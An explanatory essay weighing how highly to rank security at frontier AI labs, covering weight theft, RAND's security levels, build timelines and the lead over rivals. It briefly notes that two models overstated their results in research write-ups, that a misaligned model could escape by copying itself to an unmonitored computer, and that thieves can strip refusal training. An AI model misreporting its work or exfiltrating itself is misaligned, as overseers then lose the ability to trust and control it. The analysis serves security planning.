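# Beliefs that decide how highly to rank security at AI labs

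## What lab security protects and why its rank is disputed

Lab security is the work of stopping outsiders and insiders from stealing or tampering with an AI company's models and research secrets. It ranges from ordinary measures, such as strong passwords and guards on the data centre door, to more unusual ones, such as working out whether a foreign intelligence service has planted one of the engineers. It matters most at the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

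People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about how much effort lab security deserves. The same money and people could go to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or to regulation, or elsewhere. Some people rank security first. Others think that it's hopeless or that the labs already handle it well enough, and a few suspect that it makes things worse. Most of the disagreement comes from beliefs about five questions: how soon dangerous models will arrive, how large a lead a theft would erase, whether a lab can keep out a determined state, whether alignment is mainly a technical problem or a problem created by the race to build AI, and whether a leader would use a protected lead for safety.

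### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Training uses thousands of chips to adjust these numbers until the model does its job well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further for their own purposes.

The file is worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. The American research organisation RAND (2024) collected the available estimates in its study of how to protect model weights. They put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. The figures are dated, but a thief still avoids the cost of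 training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but that is much smaller to steal, and it may be possible to work it out from the weights.

A thief also escapes the company's supervision. An ordinary customer reaches a model through the company's servers, where the company can refuse a request, keep a log or close the account. The company can't do any of this to someone running a stolen copy on their own hardware, and it can't get the copy back. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

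In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that several uses of stolen weights would gain a thief little. A state like Russia couldn't make much money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut the original company. It would also learn little about how to build the next model, since weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the company had trained the model on internal documents and the thief could ask it about them. The thief could, however, lightly retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons work. The thief could also sell the weights to another government, though Banerjee doubts they would fetch much if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the best.

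The most valuable thing to steal from an AI lab is a model that the company hasn't released and is using to speed up its own research. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times faster. A country that had fallen behind could steal it and use it for its own research. A misaligned model could also get out without an outside thief, by copying itself to a computer that nobody is monitoring.

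The other asset is a lab's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished knowledge of how to train and run better models, such as how to design the network, clean the data, and get more out of a finished model when it runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights study, compares the theft of these secrets with the theft of weights. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that will go out of date. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method, but can then apply it to every later model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has been public for years. Someone who stole it before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but would have had an advantage in each later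 generation of models.

Algorithmic secrets are also much harder to protect than model weights. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, and almost nobody at the company needs to handle the file directly, whereas an algorithmic secret might be two sentences long and leave the building in somebody's head. For this reason, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage suspects in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that protecting a large fraction of the secrets would cost too much, and picks the weights as the realistic target. Like Brundage, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, wants much more security, but took nearly the opposite view of what to protect in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that losing GPT-4's weights wouldn't have mattered much, but that the labs were already developing the secrets behind far more powerful models and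 letting them slip at San Francisco parties.

Lab security also covers tampering, which gets less attention than theft. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, defines security as the inability to be stolen or tampered with, and gives poisoning a model's training data as one kind of tampering. An attacker could also alter the weights in place. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the example of a model in a factory, where altered weights could disrupt production. Because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, as SecurityWeek also points out, a lab could have its best model stolen without knowing.

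### The five security levels

Most people in this debate use RAND's scale, because "more security" is too vague to argue about. RAND interviewed just over thirty experts from labs, government and the security industry, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined one security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack everybody at once and hope |
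| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups for whom the lab is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year |
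| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. Protection against theft by employees starts at SL3, so a company's claim to be safe from hackers may not cover its own staff. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 RAND did not think that anyone could reach SL5 yet. A "state attacker" means a government's hacking, spying or recruitment operation against a lab, so the argument about states concerns the bottom two rows, SL4 and SL5.

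The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a matching set of five levels for algorithmic secrets, to be added to the protection a lab already gives its weights, and the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. But the scale only describes what each level of protection requires. It doesn't specify which level a given model needs, or whether reaching that level is worth giving up what else the money could buy.

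### What it means to rank security

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Suppose someone wants every American lab at SL5 because a Chinese theft would wipe out the American lead, and then learns that China is about to catch up anyway. If they drop the demand, the size of the lead was a crux for them. If they keep the demand and cite terrorists instead, it wasn't, and arguing with them about the lead would not have changed their conclusion.

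The cruxes of this dispute are hard to find, partly because "security should rank high" can mean at least three things: that improving security is better than leaving it as it is, that it matters a great deal, or that the next person or dollar should go to it.

A problem can matter enormously and still be a bad place to put extra effort. Clean drinking water is vital in a rich city, but a volunteer would add little there because the water company already provides it. People deciding where to give money or spend a career usually judge how much good extra money or work would do by a problem's importance (how much good it would do to solve it), tractability (how far extra effort would move it) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). The three factors roughly multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero, it's better to work on something else, however high the other two are.

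Much of the apparent disagreement about security comes from people answering different questions. Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist who once worked on Anthropic's security team, was talking about tractability when he said in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that security was "one of the most tractable problems in the AI safety space", because unlike alignment it doesn't require any new fundamental science. Brundage focuses more on neglectedness. A company that invests in security pays most of the cost itself, while the losses from a theft fall on the whole country or the whole world, and the company may never learn of the theft. Brundage argues that companies left alone will underspend on security, and by more than they underspend on safety.

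People who aren't excited about security tend to give one of two reasons. One is that security is intractable because nothing will stop a serious attacker from stealing the model. The other is that it isn't neglected, because labs can hire security professionals, who don't need to care about human extinction to be good at their jobs, so people worried about AI risk have no reason to make it their cause. Someone who accepts either reason can agree that a theft would be terrible and still work on something else.

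### Who ranks it where

Ladish and Heim made the early case for lab security in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, published in 2022 before ChatGPT, when it was less obvious that anyone would try to steal from an AI lab. They argued that states would come to see artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks) as a strategic technology and would target the companies building it. Their definition of security, taken from NIST, the US standards agency, includes protection against disruption and destruction, but they worried mostly about theft. In their view, if careless actors could get AGI by hacking, careful ones would feel more pressure to hurry. They concluded that a safe path to AGI would need an "extraordinary" security effort and asked people working on AI risk to start early, because security is hard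 to add later.

Later advocates went further. Situational Awareness calls locking down the labs "maybe even the single most important thing" to do now for AGI to go well, and compares the secrets inside them to the blueprints of bombers and submarines. Its argument is partly about national power and partly about safety, because a healthy lead would give the United States room to be careful. Brundage calls security the highest priority in AI policy and more urgent than safety, which he defines as the absence of accidents. Part of the argument is that security has to come first, because nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place, or insist on careful practices without knowing who has the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

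The most sweeping claim on this side is that almost nothing else matters if the leading lab can't keep its critical models away from people who will deploy them carelessly. Many safety measures work only while the developer is the one running the model. These include filters on what users may ask and most of what researchers call AI control, which tries to prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned by restricting it and watching it closely. A thief can run a stolen model without any of them. A trained habit of refusing harmful requests is part of the model itself, but a thief can train it away. The safeguards that remain are those a thief has little reason to undo: real alignment, and possibly unlearning, in which developers remove dangerous knowledge from the model. So a lab that expects its models to be stolen has to make one that is safe in a thief's hands, which is far harder than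 making one the lab can safely deploy itself.

A middle position treats security as one of four kinds of work that each improve the odds of a good outcome, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring for dangerous models, and AI companies that are both successful and careful. On this view, a small number of very good security people could make a large difference, since it's probably feasible to make theft by a state difficult and unreliable. But a cheap alignment method that kept working on systems far smarter than people could put the world in a good position even if the other three went badly. It's hard to see how excellent security could do the same, because a perfectly guarded model is still only as safe as the lab guarding it has made it.

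The largest group of those who rank security lower may be the people Brundage half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who think that labs can't protect their systems from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage considers this view reasonable but wrong. Alec Muffett makes a related argument in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, replying to RAND that protecting weights will become less important over time. He compares this effort to earlier failed attempts to control the Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. But many users held copies of each of those, which isn't yet true of the weights of an unreleased model.

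Some people would rather publish model weights than guard them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies as supporters of an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Anyone who would be happy to see the best models published has no reason to pay to secure them, since, as RAND notes, securing one copy of a file that is already public has no value. However, the letter is weak evidence of how its supporters view theft, because a company can support open models in general and still guard its own best one.

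A smaller group doubts that lab security is good. Peter Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, argues that if anybody could steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one, so better security makes the AI race more attractive to investors and governments. He leaves misuse out of the argument and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for someone mainly worried about it. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes a similar point about rival states but doesn't go so far as to call security harmful on balance.

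### The case for a high rank, premise by premise

Advocates seldom write down in one place the whole argument, which is about losing a race to a thief. It needs five premises, one for each of the beliefs that divide people. Someone who wants to rank security first because it would buy time for safety has to accept all five, though the fear of a terrorist with a stolen model is a reason for security even without the last two.

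1. Models whose theft could lead to catastrophe will arrive soon, and strong security won't be ready for them unless the work starts now. Estimates of when such models will come are called timelines. This premise fails if timelines are long enough to build security at an ordinary pace. It also fails at the other extreme, if the models come so quickly that nothing started today would be finished in time.

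2. A theft would erase a large lead. The lead is the time a follower would need to match the leader's best model without stealing it. If the follower is only a few months behind, there isn't much to erase. The same goes if it can catch up by downloading open-weight models, or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's. And a follower without enough chips might steal the model and be unable to do much with it.

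3. A lab can keep out a determined state, or can at least make theft slow and unreliable, at a price it can live with. This fails if the state gets in whatever the lab does. It fails too if the precautions hold up research so badly that the lab loses its lead by being slow.

4. More time and fewer holders would make the outcome safer. That is plausible if alignment is to a large extent a race problem, in which developers know roughly what care would look like and skip it because a rival is close. If alignment is mainly a technical problem that nobody is about to solve, the leader's own copy is about as dangerous as the stolen one. The premise also fails if better security makes winning more valuable and so speeds everyone up.

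5. The leader would spend a secure lead on safety. A secure lead is one that theft can't erase, and spending it means using the time to slow down and do safety work. A leader who uses the time to get further ahead has a well-guarded model and no more safety than before.

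## How soon models worth stealing arrive, and how long strong security takes to build

How urgent lab security is depends on when a lab will first hold a model whose theft could lead to catastrophe, and on when the lab could protect that model from the people who want it. Most forecasts of dangerous AI give only the first date, so two people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether security is urgent, because one thinks strong security takes a year to build and the other thinks it takes five.

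### Two arrival dates and one build time

Suppose a lab starts work in January 2027 on keeping out the strongest states and needs three years, so it finishes in January 2030. If the dangerous model arrives in January 2028, the lab holds it for two years without being able to protect it. If the model arrives in January 2032, the lab finishes with two years to spare. With a start date s, a build time b and an arrival date a, the exposed period is

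max(0, s + b − a)

If the lab waits a year before starting, the early arrival leaves the model exposed for three years instead of two. With the late arrival there is still no exposed period, because the lab finishes a year before the model arrives. Short timelines therefore make security more urgent. For someone who expects the model in 2028, each month of delay adds a month of exposure, while someone who is sure of 2032 could spend the money on something else and start as late as January 2029.

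But short timelines also make it more likely that the work is wasted. If a state steals the first dangerous model in 2028 and that theft alone decides the outcome, security that is ready in 2030 comes too late to help. When the first theft is decisive, starting in January 2027 is better than starting in January 2028 only if the model arrives during 2030, after the early programme would have finished and before the late one. Someone certain that the model will arrive in 2028 should look for a much faster programme or give up on this one.

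The assumption is probably too strong. If a lab trains a better model every six months, two years of exposure puts about four generations at risk but leaves later ones safe, and a stolen model goes out of date. The assumption would be closer to true if the stolen model could build its own successors.

Someone who expects models worth stealing to arrive late can have two separate reasons to rank security low today. A lab would have time to build strong security at an ordinary pace, using chips and tools that don't exist yet. Rivals would also have more time to reach the same level without stealing anything, so security would protect less.

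Security comes in degrees, though in the example it is either finished or unfinished. A lab that can't stop a top state in 2028 may still stop criminals and weaker states, and a state that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists. A lab can also delay the arrival date by holding back a model it can't protect.

### When the models may arrive

Some AI models are already worth stealing, at least to a terrorist group. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with deadlines, Anthropic describes its best models of February 2026 as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds who want chemical or biological weapons.

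The argument about states mostly concerns later models that can do AI research by themselves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary case for using its protections.

Estimates of when this will happen vary widely. Anthropic thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large top research teams in fields such as weapons and AI. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion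 would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

On Patel's view, the three-year programme in the example would finish perhaps a year late. On Erdil's, it has at least a one in five chance of finishing late and a good chance of finishing with a decade to spare. Anthropic's date is the earliest it considers possible, not a central estimate, and AI companies raise money on the promise of fast progress. A security plan still has to allow for that date, because models that arrive before the security is ready would be exposed to theft.

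*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides some direct evidence on how close automated research is. Epoch tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

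This counts against the idea that AI could replace a lab's researchers in autumn 2026. It's weaker evidence about 2028, since it tests one narrow kind of discovery at one moment. And a model that only speeds up experiments could be well worth stealing before any model can invent training methods.

A lab might also fail to notice that it has built a dangerous model. The model exists inside the company before any release, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that companies may never test some of their internal models for dangerous abilities, including versions of public models that researchers have stripped of safeguards for their own experiments. A plan to tighten security once a model proves dangerous only works if the lab tests its internal models.

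### What takes the time

When RAND published its security levels in 2024, it judged that some of the work for SL5 could take years. The most often repeated estimate is five years. SecurityWeek, citing the RAND study, reported that putting the necessary measures in place could take that long. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish cited a similar figure from RAND's 2023 interim report, but for some of the research and development alone. Ladish admitted not knowing whether the figure was right and invited the audience to prove it wrong.

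Later plans are shorter. In 2025 Nevo allowed two to three years for the proposed national effort. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the *SL5 Standard*, began work in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart (2025), the group's co-leader, put the aim at three years or less in the talk *Security* and said the field was already "probably about three years late". Most of these timelines end around 2028, counting from when each was made. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the people involved draw on the same RAND work, the later dates are goals rather than predictions, and nobody has yet built an AI data centre to this standard.

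Brundage thinks security work is slow because many parts of it involve physical things, such as chips and buildings, whereas safety work is more digital and so easier to speed up. A reasonably safe model can help researchers make the next one safer, but it can't speed up construction in the same way. Brundage expects such physical projects to take longer than the gap between model generations, so a lab that waits to see what the next model can do will start too late to secure it.

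Chips show the problem most clearly. AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators, housed in ordinary host computers. The *SL5 Standard* calls for accelerators that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the host. The chip must deny the host access to its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, run only approved code and resist someone physically opening it. A manufacturer has to design these features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a lab that asks later has to wait for another generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because their memory protection relies on a secure mode in the host's processor. According to the standard, a lab might be able to work around the manufacturers by running only combinations of operations that it has checked can't leak data, but this would make the software more complicated.

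In 2024 RAND recommended developing a device that would hold a model's weights and let other machines use them only through a narrow interface. There has been little visible progress since. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described what special hardware for weights could do if someone built it.

The building also takes a long time. The *SL5 Standard* requires rooms with access to protected information to have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes demand them. Racks that process the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, because a state attacker can learn secrets from the signals that electronics give off. That much shielding cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion. Nevo wants the government to study whether such a data centre is feasible, then build small pilots that run models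 without training them, and then build at full scale, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Each step depends on the one before it, so there is a limit to how much time extra money can save.

Even a simple rule can force a lab to redesign how it works. The *SL5 Standard* would keep weights in an isolated enclave and physically cap how fast data can leave it. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second (both numbers are illustrative), a thief who defeated every other defence would still need more than seven months to copy them out through the network. But the cap also applies to the lab's own data, so anything too large for it has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave also has to sit in a single facility. The *SL5 Standard* acknowledges that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and asks for ideas.

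Software causes a different kind of delay. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, much of it dependent on outsiders' work, while RAND's SL5 would allow only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. Rewriting it all in-house would remove some suspicious suppliers but introduce new mistakes, since far more people have looked for bugs in popular public tools. The *SL5 Standard* also calls for labs to screen outside data for hidden attacks before giving it to a model. Reliable screening is still an unsolved research problem, as the standard acknowledges, so it's hard to predict when labs could do it.

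Labs also have to vet their staff and limit their access. The *SL5 Standard* sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and has applicants fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and even they may not go in alone. The standard expresses doubt that private vetting can be good enough without government help. Yet Thiergart thinks government clearances are too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreigners they can't replace, and that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Engineers would also refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. A lab therefore has to invent a system that its staff will put up with, and then get them to follow it.

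A coordinated effort could make some security improvements fairly quickly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though work on hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how quickly some changes can be made. In early April 2026 the company began a push to harden its defences, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

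So Brundage's division between atoms and bits also applies within security. A lab could do a lot in three months if it were willing to stop other work, though Anthropic's push doesn't show that three months of work would be enough to stop a state. Anthropic also later found that it had overlooked the outside environments where other organisations tested its models.

### What the companies have planned

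In 2025 no leading company had a detailed public plan for SL5. The companies' safety policies matched security measures to a model's abilities, and mostly stopped at SL3 or SL4. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Its policy went up to about SL4 for AI that does research largely without human involvement. But the company presented the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and might not follow them if others didn't.

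OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vaguer. It requires extra protection during development for any model that has reached, or is expected by the company to reach, its top "Critical" level of capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. This rule is sensible because it takes effect before the model is finished. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* reviewed the policy in 2026 and found that the measures and their timetable were vague or missing.

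Anthropic has published the most dates. In an earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it expected that a dramatic acceleration of AI research would call for protection against theft by states. In the roadmap it updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad programme of security hardening by 1 July 2027. It also aims to have comprehensive records of its important AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of spies, saboteurs and misbehaving models.

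Anthropic has forecast that its systems could automate top research teams in early 2027. If they can, the July target would be up to half a year too late, and it isn't a target for SL5. In May 2026 the company was also sceptical that isolated networks, which are central to SL5, were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype and was measuring how much isolation would slow its staff down, but it had put off the matching physical security in favour of other work.

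The same roadmap shows quick and slow work competing for staff. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its experimental projects, including the isolated network, from mid-May to the end of September to proceed with the general hardening. It judged that the hardening would bring greater safety benefits, which may well be right given how much the spring push achieved. RAND generally advises labs to complete one level before investing in the next, but says that a lab that needs to climb several levels in a few years may have to begin the slowest measures straight away, alongside the basic ones.

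Nevo and the SL5 Task Force propose that labs build the ability to reach SL5 but not switch it on until they need it, because the daily restrictions slow research most. The task force wants labs to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. This works only if a lab sees the dangerous model coming at least six months ahead and is willing to slow down when its rivals are closest.

If security isn't ready in time, a company can still halt development, which delays the arrival of models worth stealing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists commitments to do this if dangerous capabilities appear before the right protections. But in 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed the company to do less if a competitor went ahead without similar protection. Someone who trusts these commitments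 needs to worry less about short timelines than someone who expects companies to use the exceptions.

### Whether better AI will secure the labs in time

A fairly good reply to worries about long build times is that a lab with a model that a state would badly want to steal can use that model to improve its security. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a 2024 post, makes this case mainly for insider threats, on the grounds that most outside hackers begin by gaining an employee's access.

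The post focuses more on precautions that are too tedious for people than on AI finding bugs. An AI could read every command an engineer types, block the very suspicious ones before they run and pass the doubtful ones to a colleague. It could write the long, fiddly lists of permissions that give each program only the access it needs, which companies rarely bother with. Engineers could also lose the power to run risky commands themselves and instead ask an AI administrator in plain English. The post describes its argument as plausible but not airtight, and it assumes that the guarding AI is trustworthy.

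Labs have started to do some of this. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development records is close to what the post proposed. The company has also built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, and compared it with a programme that paid outsiders to find ways past its filters against biological weapons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks to months. That saves a lot of time on one kind of security testing, but a filter on what a model will answer is much easier to test than a company's whole network.

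Attackers are also getting faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders, who have to test them, get approval and coordinate before installing anything on an important system. So even if AI eventually helps both sides equally, there could be a dangerous period when only attackers have adopted the new tools.

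Some people who replied to the 2024 post doubted that defenders would gain so much. One, who had experience managing access, argued that good permissions require changing how people do their jobs, and that employees annoyed by the new rules can threaten to join a competitor. AI can write the rules quickly, but it can't make employees accept them. Another person warned that an AI with power over the whole company's security would be the best thing for a spy to subvert, since it could then delete the evidence and accuse whoever noticed.

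The AI defence argument is strongest for monitoring, permissions and code, where the work is mostly software and a lab could deploy a good model within weeks. It is much weaker for a chip that has already gone to the factory or a data centre built with the wrong walls. Someone who believes the argument can reasonably leave some software work for future models, but has more reason to spend money now on hardware, buildings and getting staff used to restrictions. Someone who expects dangerous models in 2027 can't count on most of the hardware and buildings being ready, and would do better to start with measures that take three months.

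## How large a lead a theft would erase

A thief who steals a model could often have built or downloaded something as good later. A theft therefore saves roughly the length of the lead, which is the time a follower would need to catch up without stealing. A foreign lab two years from matching the best American model would save two years by stealing it. If the lab is only two months away, the thief takes a large risk to save two months, and an American company that spent billions on stopping the theft has protected only a two-month lead.

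### Four different gaps

The size of the gap a theft would close depends on who steals the model, which people often don't specify. Criminals and small states can't train a frontier model, so without a theft they would use models they can download. For them, the gap is between the best closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers, and the best open-weight models.

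The gap between rival American labs is smaller. Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score, and in May 2026 the best scores for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within about three points of each other. Epoch AI says the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so three points are less than three months of progress. A theft by one of these companies from another would erase only a small lead, unless their unreleased models are much further apart than their public ones.

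Most arguments about state attackers concern the lead over Chinese labs. Epoch AI estimates that this lead has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. It overlaps with the lead over open models because Chinese companies make most of the best open models, but a Chinese lab can also keep its best model private.

Each company also has a gap between the best model its staff can use and the best one the public can use. A thief who gets into the lab can take the internal model, so this gap adds to whichever other gap applies.

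Almost all published figures are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the closed models that the follower has just matched. The lead as defined here is forward-looking. It is the time the follower will take to match what the leader has now. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on several tests with R1 on 20 January 2025. Those 4.3 months were the forward-looking gap in September, when nobody could have measured it, and the backward-looking gap in January. If both sides improve at a steady pace, the two figures are equal, but if the leader has just made a big jump, the backward-looking figure is too small.

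### When a few months matter

A small gap between a lab's best model and the best open model is a good reason to rank security lower. If an open model will match the lab's best one in four months, perfect security can delay everyone else by at most four months.

The argument gets weaker once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader finishes a model that makes its research five times faster, the figure Banerjee uses, and a follower is four months from building a similar one. During those four months, the leader does twenty months of research at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays four months behind, but that gap now represents twenty months of research at the old pace. Stealing the model on the day the leader finished it would have let the follower speed up at the same time and avoid this gap. The example assumes that both have enough chips to get the same speed-up, but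 a thief often wouldn't have enough.

So far the effect is smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. At that rate, a four-month lead represents less than eight months of research without AI.

A lead of a few months can also matter to people who aren't in a race. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the time open models take to catch up with closed ones as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download a model that hacks as well. A theft could leave defenders less time to do this.

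### What the measurements found

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare AI models even if they were tested on different benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It uses a statistical model to estimate from the scores both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023, or about seven points. For the first five months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or eight points. For each day in the period, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

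This method favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers refitted the index many times on resampled data. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When they instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months, since it equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch adds that the four-month figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't always release their best models.

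The lag is longer for hacking. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests that the institute itself ran in the summer of 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it did about as well as a closed model from nearly seven months before. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models were catching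 up on its tests.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler method on 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the developers aren't supposed to have seen. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

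The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a long lag. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

| When | Follower and test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open models, general ability | 3 (average since 2023) | Epoch AI |
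| May 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| 2026 | Open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| July 2026 | Open models, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Open models, hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

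### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because developers can prepare for some tests but not others. A company can train its model on problems like those in a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's answers from its training data. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

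The private figures also have problems, some of which make the gap look too large. People who run private tests often reach Chinese models through other companies' servers, to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics benchmarks and has access to most of its problems. The LessWrong post acknowledges both points but also suggests, as speculation, that the gap is even larger on real work than on private tests, because the big closed labs have more customers and more varied data to learn from. That seems plausible, and a thief usually wants a model for real work, so eight to ten months is probably a better estimate for this purpose than four.

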